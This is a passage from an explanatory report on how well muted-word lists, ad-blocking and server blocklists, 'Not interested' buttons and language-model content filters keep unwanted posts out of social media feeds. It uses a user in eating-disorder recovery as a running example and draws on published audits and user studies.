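This can happen even if the platform has no list of forbidden words. Platforms seldom publish the words they suppress, so people guess from posts that did badly and from what other users tell them, and some guess wrong. Someone who wrongly believes that TikTok suppresses a word will avoid it as carefully as someone who is right, so the bereaved user's filter misses both people's posts. She can mute "unalive" once she knows about it, but she will then also lose the jokes, news reports and prevention messages that use the word.

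### People who keep word filters

Users who filter words report the same failures in interviews. In *Ignorance is not Bliss* (2025), Heung, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 23 disabled social media users about dealing with abuse. Most had never used a word filter. Those who had were mostly creators filtering the comments they received. One said she was "constantly updating" her filters with new versions of an insulting phrase. Another entered the words of a comment that a pornographic account kept leaving, but the comments still came through.

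Filters also removed harmless comments. A woman who posted about chronic illness added "herbal" to her filter to block repeated spam promising herbal cures, then worried that she was losing genuine comments about herbal tea. A man using a ready-made filter on Twitch, a live-streaming site, found that it hid words he didn't consider offensive.

Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, had 24 people try several moderation controls on a simulated feed. One was a word filter, and the others hid posts that software had rated as toxic. Participants found the word filter easy to understand but a lot of work to fill in. One wanted help with slight changes in spelling, and another boasted that they could invent 20 or 30 ways to write a blocked word. A third was uncomfortable typing a slur into the filter. Participants also complained that word filters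 ignore context. An Australian pointed out that a swear word that shocks people elsewhere is often friendly in Australia.

One participant said that people might not know in advance what was going to bother them, which makes it hard to choose words to block. Another said that the more time she spent curating her Twitter feed, the more it irritated her when something unwanted appeared. If that reaction is common, a filter's remaining mistakes may annoy people more as the filter improves.

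List-keepers also can't easily tell how well their lists work. In *Designing Word Filter Tools for Creator-led Comment Moderation* (Jhaver, 2022), nineteen creators said they struggled to write good filters because it was hard to see what the filters actually caught. Jhaver's team responded by building FilterBuddy, which suggests spelling variants, shows which comments a new entry would catch before the creator adds it, and lets creators share lists. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hate, calls most existing filters rudimentary and also wants platforms to make them easier to share.

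These studies show which problems people run into, but not how often, because the samples were small and the researchers sought out people likely to have seen abusive or toxic posts. Filtering comments is also harder than filtering a feed, because someone harassing a creator is writing to that one person and may notice that a comment has vanished and try again with different words. Our user's filter should face less deliberate evasion, but it has the same trouble with context.

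### Ad-blocking lists

Ad-blocking lists are a large-scale test of whether sharing the work among many people helps. EasyList, the most widely used, is a set of rules telling a browser which parts of a web page to block or hide. More than 173 million devices were using it in January 2019. *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) traced its history from 2009 to 2018. In those nine years, 27 editors added 534,020 rules, about 160 a day, and removed 448,479. The list grew from 3,250 rules to more than 73,000.

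Editors fix mistakes fairly quickly once users report them, but the reports can take much longer to arrive. Where Alrizah and colleagues could match a report to a correction, editors took an average of six days to deal with an advertisement that the list had missed and two days to unblock something harmless. Among 570 cases of wrongly blocked content that the researchers could recreate, more than half had lasted over a month before anyone reported them. The researchers could not measure how long missed advertisements went unreported.

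Our user would probably find wrongly blocked posts harder to spot than EasyList's mistakes, because a muted post leaves no visible gap. When EasyList blocks something it shouldn't, a menu may stop working or a picture may disappear, and visitors can see that the page is broken.

Advertisers have a strong financial reason to get past EasyList, and many try. Some change the technical details the list uses to recognise their ads. Alrizah and colleagues found 553 cases where the editors replaced a rule to catch up with one kind of change, after an average delay of 10.3 days. Other advertisers move to new web addresses. The number of advertising servers on the list rose from 505 in 2009 to 15,500 in January 2019, and one company accounted for 8,541 additions from September 2016 onwards.

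About half of the servers that Alrizah and colleagues examined lost all their measurable traffic within three days of being listed. This doesn't necessarily mean that listing them stopped the ads, because most of these servers had only just appeared, and some advertising companies generate addresses at random and can switch to a new one. In a separate test of 1,400 servers, only 61% had significantly less traffic after the editors listed them. Neither figure is a recall rate, because many visitors don't use an ad blocker, and a server can keep most of its traffic even if the list works perfectly for those who do.

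The editors also have to trade recall against precision without knowing what a new rule will do. *Blocked or Broken?* (Smith, Livshits and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a volunteer who finds a tracking script on one website. A rule that blocks the script only on that site is safe but leaves it running everywhere else. A general rule stops it everywhere but may break sites the volunteer has never visited, and the volunteer finds out only when users complain. Smith and colleagues conclude that lists end up too cautious in some places and too aggressive in others. They trained software to predict whether a rule will break a page. Given one page that a rule had broken and one that it hadn't, the software would rate the broken one as riskier about 88% of the time.

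*Who Filters the Filters* applied EasyList to 10,000 websites and found that about 90% of the rules for blocking page resources provided no benefit. Some of those rules may matter on sites outside the sample, but the result still fits the long tail of rare words described in the last section.

It is hard to say whether a volunteer list of diet words would do better or worse than EasyList. Advertising companies have more reason to evade a filter than people posting recipes do. But an advertisement usually has to load from an address that the editors can block, and a diet post has no such fixed feature. EasyList also depends on an enormous number of users to report its mistakes, and a recovery charity with a few hundred subscribers would have far fewer people to do this.

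### Blocking whole servers

Mastodon is a social network of thousands of independently run servers, each with its own members and rules. A server's moderators can't delete posts on another server, so their main defence against a badly run one is to block it entirely. The block removes everything from that server, so its members can't get past it by changing their spelling. They can still move to a new server, but that takes more effort than changing a word.

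Many moderators start from shared blocklists, some of which include a server only if enough other communities have blocked it. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that requires a server to appear on at least 15 of 27 source lists. This rule protects a server from one moderator's grudge, but it must also delay the listing of a new source of abuse, because 15 source lists have to add it first. The list's maintainers acknowledge that their updates are slow, and the maintainers of other lists admit to a bias towards English-language sources or the concerns of richer countries.

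Blocking a server by mistake does a lot of harm because it cuts off all its members, including those who have done nothing wrong. Two moderators told Zhang and colleagues that they wanted to block very large servers they thought were poorly moderated, but doing so would have cut their own members off from a huge number of people. Another worried that hostile users might organise complaints to get the servers of minority groups blocked, as already happens to individual accounts on other networks. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much abuse the lists stop, so their study is better evidence about how moderators use lists than about how well lists work.

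### Where lists work well

Lists still have advantages. People who tried Jhaver and colleagues' simulated feed could predict what a word filter would do, but the sliders puzzled them. One participant compared two insulting comments and couldn't see why the slider treated one as worse than the other. When a word filter misses a post, the user can see that it contains none of her words and add one. She doesn't have to trust anybody's definition of "toxic", and the filter treats the same words the same way every time.

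Checking a post against a list of a few dozen words also takes a computer almost no time. X runs this check before scoring, so the ranker doesn't have to score muted posts. The user does most of the work, which is thinking of the words to mute.

Shared lists can be less open than personal ones. Zhang and colleagues looked at 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users and found that only 364 (20.1%) published their blocklists. Fewer than half of those gave any reasons. Some popular shared lists draw on sources that their maintainers won't name, so subscribers can see which servers are blocked but can't always find out why.

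A blocklist works best when the thing to avoid has a fixed name, and the clearest case is a single account. Blocking an account covers everything it posts, however the posts are worded. All 23 people in Heung and colleagues' study had blocked someone, and several described it as a relief. Blocking works less well against a determined harasser, who can open another account. One participant described an abuser who was already on at least a fourth numbered version of the same username. Blocking also does little on a feed like TikTok's, where most posts come from strangers whom the user has had no reason to block.

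Blocklists also suit events and spoilers, because the vocabulary is small and known in advance, and people discussing the event have no reason to disguise the topic. A football fan who wants to avoid a result until the evening can mute both teams, the competition and the likely scorers. The list can be very broad because the fan needs it for only a few hours. It would still miss some posts, such as a picture of the scoreboard with no caption.

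Our user's problem is different because diet content has no fixed name, its vocabulary changes, and she needs protection for months. Her list can still remove particular accounts and the most common terms, which may be useful. Blocking the ten accounts whose videos she finds hardest to stop watching might well help her more than blocking ten more words, especially if those accounts post often.

### Measuring a muted-word list

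To measure the recall of a typical muted-word list, researchers would need people who already keep one. They would collect the posts each person's feed would show with the list turned off, and ask her which ones she would reject, without telling her which her list matches. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter used much of the method this would require, but it didn't test anyone's muted words.

The main practical difficulty is that unwanted posts may be rare among the thousands that a list leaves alone. Suppose that a user's pool contains 1,000 posts and her list matches 25 of them, of which she says 20 are unwanted. She can't judge the other 975, so she looks at a random 200 and rejects six. Scaling up gives about 29 missed posts, and recall is

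20/(20 + 29) ≈ 41%

The six rejections could easily have been three or ten by chance. A 95% confidence interval for the number of missed posts runs from about 11 to 63, which puts her recall between 24% and 65%. To produce a useful estimate for a typical list, a study would need many more judgements from each person, or many people. It would also have to average different uses separately, since a list of football teams and a list of diet words have little in common.

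Asking people to look at what they have muted may also harm them. Our user would have to read the posts she is trying to avoid. A clinician or a friend could judge the posts for her, but the measured recall would then depend on their idea of what she wants.

None of the studies of word filters described here made this measurement. Heung and colleagues and Jhaver and colleagues asked people about their experiences, and Stewart and colleagues had millions of posts but no data on which ones readers would have rejected. A platform could make part of the measurement without unmuting anything. X's filter already identifies the posts that each list removes, and X could use its feed survey to ask people with muted words whether a post they had just seen was one they had hoped to avoid. The answers would give an estimate of the misses that reach the feed. To calculate recall, X would also have to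 run the removed posts through its ranker, which it doesn't do now, to find out how many would have reached the feed.

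## Do "Not interested" buttons do better than lists?

Muting a word removes the posts that contain it and changes nothing else about the feed. When our user presses "Not interested" on the video of somebody weighing almonds, she gives the ranker a new example to learn from. If the ranker has learned to treat diet videos alike, it should then lower the scores of other diet videos too, including those whose captions contain none of her muted words. She also doesn't have to think of any words to mute.

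However, the ranker weighs each press against everything else she does, whereas her muted words work the same way whatever she watches. In the earlier example, a few presses lowered the eating video's score from 0.55 to 0.35. Suppose she then has a bad week and finishes six such videos. If the predicted probability of "Not interested" falls from 0.030 to 0.015 and the probability of watching to the end rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the score becomes 0.05 + 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.60, so the video scores higher than it did before she pressed anything.

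### An audit of TikTok's button

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's "Not interested" button on automated accounts with identical histories. The researchers ran the app on simulated phones, recorded the messages it sent TikTok about what one account had watched, and replayed them from new accounts. TikTok then personalised the new accounts' feeds much as it had the original's. The researchers could make one copy press the button and another skip, and compare what each received.

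The researchers did five runs on each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting). Each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every on-topic video in its feed and skipped the rest. In the second, copies of that account rejected the topic. Some skipped every video within two seconds, while others watched each on-topic video and then pressed "Not interested". In the third, half the copies carried on as before and the other half went back to watching the topic.

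Kaplan and colleagues used a language model to classify which videos were on topic. They considered matching hashtags instead, but many videos have none, and people invent new tags and euphemisms. In a check against human judges, the model missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably too low.

A separate test on cooking alone gave the clearest result. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that pressed the button. The 4.75% share was not significantly different from that of an account with no history. It was 84% lower than the share for accounts that kept watching, even though the accounts that pressed the button had also watched each video before rejecting it. A word list with a recall of 85% would cut unwanted posts in a feed by about as much only if those posts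 were spread evenly through the ranking.

The 15 full runs were less consistent.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic videos in the first 200, after watching the topic | 89 | 76 | 89 |
| On-topic videos in 200, with no interest shown | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs in which pressing worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
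| Relapses after pressing | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A run counts as a relapse if the account that went back to watching received significantly more on-topic videos than its twin that kept rejecting them. That happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after pressing "Not interested". The button seems to prevent relapses better, but the sample is small. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time.

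Because the statistical test was strict, some topics may also have started to return without counting as a relapse. If the account that kept pressing the button saw 10 cooking videos in 200, its twin would have had to see at least 25 to count as relapsing. An account can go back to watching a topic only if the feed still shows it some videos on that topic. The button may prevent relapses partly by leaving fewer chances to start one, which might also explain why relapses were less common for betting, the rarer topic, than for cooking.

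Kaplan and colleagues mention TikTok's keyword filter but did not test it, so their audit can't show whether the button works better than a list. They also warn against assuming that real users would get the same results. Their accounts consistently rejected one topic and never took up a new one, whereas a person might press the button twice and then start watching videos on another topic. Many TikTok users say the button doesn't work, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that a statistically clear reduction can still fall short of what people expect. The European Commission found that the button stops working after a while, which may be partly because people stop pressing it and start watching the unwanted videos again.

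### Two studies of YouTube that disagree

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, had already tested similar buttons with real people. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (September 2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. Research assistants then judged whether YouTube's later recommendations were too similar to the videos people had rejected.

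"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations compared with sending no feedback. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. One participant complained that the unwanted videos always came back eventually.

YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. According to The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, a YouTube spokeswoman said that viewers can ask to avoid a particular video or channel, but that the controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection has some force. In one example from Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a person rejected a Fox News segment about Justin Trudeau and later got one by the same presenter about transgender people. Perhaps that person was only tired of Trudeau.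 But YouTube also conceded that none of these buttons was meant to remove a topic, which is what our user needs.

YouTube added that the volunteers did not represent its users. Tubefilter (2022) made the same point and noted that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair, although people who install an extension to report bad recommendations may get recommendations that are unusually hard to change.

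In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) found almost the reverse order. In August 2022 they set up automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, atheist criticism of religion, the American political left and the political right. Each account then rejected the topic 40 times, using the same method each time.

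| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in on-topic homepage videos (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The audit by Liu and colleagues also comes close to comparing a button with a list directly, because "Don't recommend channel" works much like adding an account to a blocklist. After the accounts used it, 10–24% of their homepage videos were still on topic, depending on the topic, and nearly all of these came from channels they hadn't blocked. After "Not interested", the range was 0–10%. "Not interested" reduced recommendations from channels that the accounts had never rejected, which a list can't do. However, the comparison involves a list of channels rather than words, and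 each percentage is based on only 50 recommendations.

Differences in how often people pressed the button could explain much of the disagreement between the studies. In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, only 6,147 of the volunteers rejected any videos, and they rejected about five each. Suppose each press removes the same fraction of the remaining unwanted recommendations. If Mozilla's 11% came from five presses on one topic, 40 presses would remove about 61%. If it came from a single press, because each volunteer's five rejections concerned different topics, 40 would remove about 99%. The 88% that Liu and colleagues found lies between the two. The assumption is crude, but it shows that a button can be effective when pressed many times even if one press does almost nothing.

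Mozilla's volunteers could also keep watching the kind of video they had rejected, which the automated accounts did not do. Mozilla concedes that such viewing may have justified some of the later recommendations.

The ranking of the buttons by effectiveness is harder to explain. The channel button should do better in a study of people who press rarely, because blocking a channel takes full effect at once, while presses of "Not interested" may need to accumulate. But the channel button worked best even when Mozilla counted only recommendations from other channels. Mozilla suggests that YouTube may treat a blocked channel as a strong general complaint, but the automated accounts' results don't fit that explanation well.

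A change to YouTube's ranker is a less likely explanation, since Mozilla stopped collecting data less than two months before the other study began. Such changes matter more over longer periods. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier audits after more than three years and got different results. Following an account had affected the feed most in the earlier audits, but watching videos did in the new ones. The TikTok relapse counts may therefore soon be out of date too. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues also found that using a different measure on the same data could completely change the findings.

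Mozilla found that the buttons had a weaker effect beside a playing YouTube video than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found that no control had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video. The current video probably influences these recommendations more than past feedback does. If our user opens one diet video, YouTube is likely to offer her others, however often she has rejected them.

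### A change of mind or a lapse?

We can't tell from the audit whether TikTok was wrong to bring the videos back, though the word "relapse" suggests it was. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts were programs and had no preferences. If a person rejects cooking videos in January and watches several in June, she may have taken up cooking, and a feed that kept hiding them would be serving a preference she no longer has. But our user, watching diet videos again after a hard week, may be doing what she wanted protection from. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, her impulsive self would be watching against the wishes of her considering self.

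A ranker can't distinguish these cases if both people watch in the same way. Suppose that, among users who once pressed "Not interested" on diet videos, 30% have changed their minds and 70% still don't want the videos but find them hard to resist. Both groups finish 60% of those that appear. After one of these users finishes a video,

probability of a change of mind = (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.3

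which is the same as before. Ten more finished videos would leave it at 0.3. Meanwhile the ranker's prediction that she will finish the next one gets more confident, so the score rises.

A direct response from the user gives the ranker more information. If 40% of the people who had lapsed would press the button again after watching, compared with 5% of those who had changed their minds, a press would lower the probability of a change of mind from 30% to about 5%. Not pressing it would raise the probability only to 40%, because most people who lapse don't press the button. There might be other signs of a lapse, such as watching late at night, but to learn which signs matter, a platform would first have to ask some users whether they were glad they had watched.

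*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) proposes letting users decide in advance how much their later behaviour should count. A "show less" request could adapt as they watch, but an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. For example, reading one article about a topic would not end a month-long pause. Trattner cites the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which recommend that feedback have lasting effects.

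Such a pause would sometimes block videos that a person had come to want. She could end it in the settings, a small nuisance if she remembers that it exists. A pause that lapses as soon as she watches something would end when our user most needs it, so the binding version looks clearly better for her. The adaptive version is probably fine for someone bored with cooking videos.

A binding pause, like a limit on a topic, covers only the posts that the platform recognises. Facebook's new controls that accept plain-language requests have a different weakness. Meta combines the requests with its existing signals, so a user's behaviour could still outweigh their requests.

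### Who knows about the buttons?

Many YouTube users don't know about the buttons meant to remove unwanted recommendations. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults about YouTube's controls and adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of its adult users. About 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed, and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone knew about "Dislike". Among people who knew about each button and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used "Not interested" to remove them, but only 38% had used "Dislike" to do so.

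People who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" at 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness and "Not interested" at 3.4, but in the tests with automated accounts, "Not interested" worked better. The users may have been judging by what they could see, since it's easier to notice that a blocked channel has gone than that a topic has shrunk from a quarter of the homepage to a twentieth.

Platforms could make these buttons much easier to find. YouTube puts "Not interested" in a menu beside each recommendation, and TikTok users have to press and hold the video or open the "Share" menu, which is an odd place for an option to reject a video. When Mozilla put its own button directly on YouTube videos, volunteers gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those who had only YouTube's controls. A few very active people made that difference statistically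 uncertain. Without them, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

Liu and colleagues did not survey teenagers, and the evidence about younger users mostly concerns what the apps offer them. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, reviewed the controls on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers and found that they varied widely and that outsiders know little about how they change a feed, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* that more than half of 86 child safety features tested were broken, buried or missing. Many of those features are not feed controls, so the result is weak evidence about "Not interested" in particular.

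In December 2026, Meta also began letting American teenagers on Instagram opt out of the algorithm, as the first part of its settlement with the states (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). They don't have to reject videos one at a time, but they still have to choose to opt out.

### Users acting together

Many recommenders predict what one person will like partly from the behaviour of similar people, so users can also try to change each other's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of such platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change what other people see. Some campaigns ask people to like and comment on posts by authors who seem to get too little reach.

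Fedorova and colleagues built a model to find out when such a campaign would work. The recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in a table of users' ratings, so it can lose a small group's tastes. Suppose 90 users rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while ten rate the niche book 1 and the popular one 0. In this example, the strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the number of users who share it, or about 9.5 for the popular book and 3.2 for the niche one. If the recommender drops every pattern with a strength below 4, it keeps no information about the ten users' tastes and recommends the popular book to them too.

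If 20 of the majority also give the niche book a rating of η, the weaker pattern rises above 4 once η exceeds about 0.64, and the ten users get the book they want. But η must stay below 1, or the recommender will treat the niche book as the 20 users' own preference. Within that range, the campaign helps some users without hurting anyone. It also benefits a platform that wants engagement, because it adds interactions, so a protest against the algorithm can serve the company's objective.

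Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. The campaign significantly improved recommendations for readers with niche tastes and barely changed the recommender's overall accuracy. However, it was a huge campaign, in which 80% of the users who mainly read the most popular books took part.

This theory is about promoting items, but our user wants to remove some. If many people in recovery pressed "Not interested" on diet videos, a ranker might learn that people with histories like hers reject them, and she might see fewer without pressing the button 40 times herself. But an organised group could use the same tactic to suppress the posts of someone it disliked.

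## Can a filter that judges meaning catch what a list misses?

A muted word covers one spelling, and pressing "Not interested" rejects one video without giving a reason. Neither control lets our user ask for what she wants, which is a feed without diet content. A *meaning-based filter* could let her ask for that, because it uses a trained classifier or language model to judge what each post is about. It could remove a post that begins "how I lost the weight" even though she never muted those words.

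### From a description to a decision

The user defines a category by describing it in ordinary language or by labeling examples "keep" or "remove" to train a model. The model then scores how well each new post fits the category, and the filter removes every post that scores above a threshold.

Our user might write: "Hide posts about dieting, losing weight or restricting food, including videos of what people eat in a day. Keep posts about recovering from an eating disorder." Suppose that a week's candidate pools again contain 50 diet posts she would reject, and that scores run from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, three thresholds might work out like this:

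| Threshold | Diet posts removed | Other posts removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 3 | 60% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 42 | 14 | 84% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 47 | 47 | 94% | 50% |

Her muted words had a recall of 40% and a precision of 80%, so in this example the filter does better on both measures at a threshold of 0.8. Early in her recovery, she might well choose 0.3 and accept the lower precision. Some filters that use language models output only "remove" or "keep", so how much they remove depends on the wording of the description instead of a threshold, and "anything about food" covers far more than "advice on losing weight".

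With a competent model, she could expect roughly these results:

| Post | Muted words | Filter using text only | Filter using text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How I lost the weight" | Miss it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Recipe captioned "k3to" | Miss it | Probably removes it | Probably removes it |
| Somebody weighing almonds, captioned "my usual Tuesday" | Miss it | Misses it | Probably removes it |
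| Joke about calories in a physics class | Wrongly remove it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Recovery post that mentions calories | Wrongly remove it | Probably keeps it | Probably keeps it |
| Friend's beach photo that makes her compare bodies | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |

The model has learned from its training text how people talk about diets, so the filter covers many terms that our user has never come across and should catch many of the diet posts that her list misses. The beach photo gets through because it isn't about dieting. She would reject it because of its effect on her, but her description doesn't mention that effect.

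### Written descriptions against keyword rules

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people can build such filters. They asked 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to imagine that they had made a viral video about gun control and wanted to remove unwanted comments. Each participant labelled 100 real YouTube comments "keep" or "remove", so the researchers could check each filter against its maker's own judgments. Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. One learned from examples they labelled, one applied keyword rules they wrote, and one passed their written descriptions, or prompts, to a language model.

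Prompts had a recall 0.23 higher than keyword rules, so they caught about 23 more of every 100 unwanted comments, with no significant difference in precision. Their recall was also 0.21 higher than that of labelling.

The extra recall came with more mistaken removals, though. Participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments on average, so a recall gain of 0.23 means about eight more correct removals. But the tools handled almost the same share of all 100 comments correctly, which implies that prompts also removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep. Our user would probably accept that, but a creator who is afraid of losing genuine comments might not.

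The comparison may still understate the advantage over an ordinary list of muted words, because the keyword tool was unusually good. It suggested similar phrases, recognised spelling variants, and let people combine conditions, such as an insult with a political party's name. X's muted words feature does none of this. However, the researchers chose comments so that about half would count as toxic, and any of these filters would have lower precision in a feed where unwanted posts are rarer.

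When writing prompts, participants on average came within 5% of their best combined score for precision and recall in the first five minutes, and improved little after that. Keyword rules started much lower but kept improving, and the gap in recall narrowed from 0.28 after five minutes to 0.23 after fifteen. Participants found it more tiring to refine their existing descriptions than to add new categories of unwanted comments. They tended to add categories, and precision levelled off or fell slightly as a result.

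Some participants used prompts to imitate the other tools. They listed insults in their descriptions, hoping the model would catch respellings without generalising any further, or pasted in comments as examples. One complained that the filter failed to remove a comment they had pasted in word for word. When Wang and colleagues asked which tool people would use in real life, there was no clear favourite.

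The filter used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, which is now several generations old. A current model would presumably follow instructions better and would be unlikely to ignore an exact example. Newer models can also process pictures, which the filter did not use. But they can't supply a distinction that the user never wrote down, so better models alone may not keep the gains from levelling off.

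### A filter for images and text

On picture-based platforms, an author can put a harmless caption on an unwelcome image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built MAP-V, a browser extension that uses several AI models to filter such posts. One model turns the user's complaint into a rule, which she can edit before it takes effect. Another describes the picture without access to the rule. A third checks the caption and the description against the rule, and is instructed to remove a post only if explicit facts support removal. If the user appeals a removal, another model proposes an exception.

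The researchers tested MAP-V on 473 deliberately confusing posts from the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Zhihu. Two experts decided which of the posts three imaginary users would want removed.

| Filter | Unwanted posts removed (of 92) | Acceptable posts removed (of 381) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 19 | 63 | 21% | 23% |
| Language model, text only | 68 | 202 | 74% | 25% |
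| One model judging text and images | 80 | 324 | 87% | 20% |
| MAP-V without images | 13 | 6 | 14% | 68% |
| Full MAP-V | 80 | 52 | 87% | 61% |

Unwanted posts made up 19% of the test, so a filter that removed posts at random would have a precision of about 19%. Keywords did only slightly better. The single model with access to images was practically no better than chance, because it caught 87% of the unwanted posts by removing 85% of all posts. A newer model that can process images doesn't guarantee a better filter. MAP-V caught the same number of unwanted posts with about a sixth as many wrong removals, so dividing up the work and requiring explicit evidence seem to have helped a great deal.

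Zhang and colleagues also conclude that filters without images offer no protection against misleading captions. The table supports this less strongly, since the text-only language model caught 68 of the 92 unwanted posts, though it did so by removing more than half of the test set. Without images, MAP-V may have failed mainly because it still required explicit evidence and had less of it.

The experts' labels are also uncertain, because they initially disagreed on 100 of the 473 posts and settled those by discussion, and no real user judged the posts. Even with 87% recall, the filter would leave 13 of every 100 diet posts in our user's pool, enough to fill all ten slots if they outranked everything else.

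The researchers then had 19 people use MAP-V on their own feeds for a week. It processed 66,603 posts and blocked 5,103 of them, under 746 different rules. More than half of the rules took effect at most twice, which suggests that people's dislikes are too varied for a short menu of platform topics. The reported precision was 96%, but the researchers counted every block that users didn't appeal as correct, and users may not have checked what was removed or bothered to appeal. The reported recall of 73% has a similar weakness, because an unwanted post counted as a miss only if the user responded by adding a filter.

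Participants rated their control over the feed at 6.3 out of 7 with MAP-V and about 3.5 with the platforms' own tools, though people who volunteer to try a new tool may rate it generously.

### What happened when Nextdoor filtered for everyone

Nextdoor is a social network where people talk to their neighbours under their real names. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials there, each with 100,000 users. The company, not the user, decided what to filter.

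In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Many people saw offensive comments before anyone reported them, so views of such comments fell by only 12%. People could switch the filter off for any post, but did so less than 1% of the time.

The second trial began in November 2023. Google's Perspective tool gave new posts and comments a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and Nextdoor hid those that scored 0.70 or more, without waiting for reports. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Based on the published averages, views of offensive comments fell by about 70%.

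In both trials, people did not significantly change how often they visited, how much they viewed or how much they posted, and they wrote as much offensive material as before. Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out a weak filter as the explanation. They suspect that hidden filtering doesn't change behaviour because people never learn that their posts were filtered.

A simpler explanation may be that offensive posts were rare. In the second trial, only about one in 1,700 posts that people without the filter viewed was offensive. Removing nearly all of these hardly changes a feed, so it would be odd if people had started visiting more or less often. But diet posts may fill a tenth of our user's feed or all of it, and removing them might well change how long she stays.

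The trials also measured only behaviour, not users' ratings of the feed or their wellbeing, so people may have been glad not to see the offensive posts, or may not have noticed. The result is still useful to a company because it suggests that removing a small amount of unpleasant material doesn't reduce engagement. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers say they kept control of the analysis and the decision to publish.

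### What Threads, Instagram and Facebook offer

Meta now accepts requests about topics on all three of its large feeds. Threads, its text-based network, introduced private requests in June 2026. A user can ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article. Instagram's Your Algorithm lists the topics the system has inferred from a user's behaviour and lets the user add or remove topics. Social Media Today reported that users of the version for short videos can tap a topic to see examples of what it covers.

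In October, Facebook added a chatbot that lets users describe what they want in their own words. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that it may also ask follow-up questions after a user presses "Not interested". That could help our user explain that she objects to calorie counting, not to almonds.

Whether such a request removes posts or only changes their scores makes a big difference to her. Meta's *User Control*, a guide that the company updated in March 2026, describes the controls in noticeably different terms:

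| Control | What the user provides | What Meta promises |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Words | Words or emojis | To hide posts that contain them |
| Your Algorithm and Dear Algo | Topics | "More or less" of those topics |
| "Not interested" | A press on a recommended post | To take the feedback into account |
| The X on a Facebook post | A press on the post | To hide that post and show fewer like it |

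Word matching is the only category-wide control in this table that is supposed to hide posts. In Meta's example, a vegetarian hides "meat", "steak" and "carnivore diet". That person would presumably still see a video captioned "perfect ribs every time". A topic request is supposed only to reduce posts on a topic, and the guide doesn't specify by how much.

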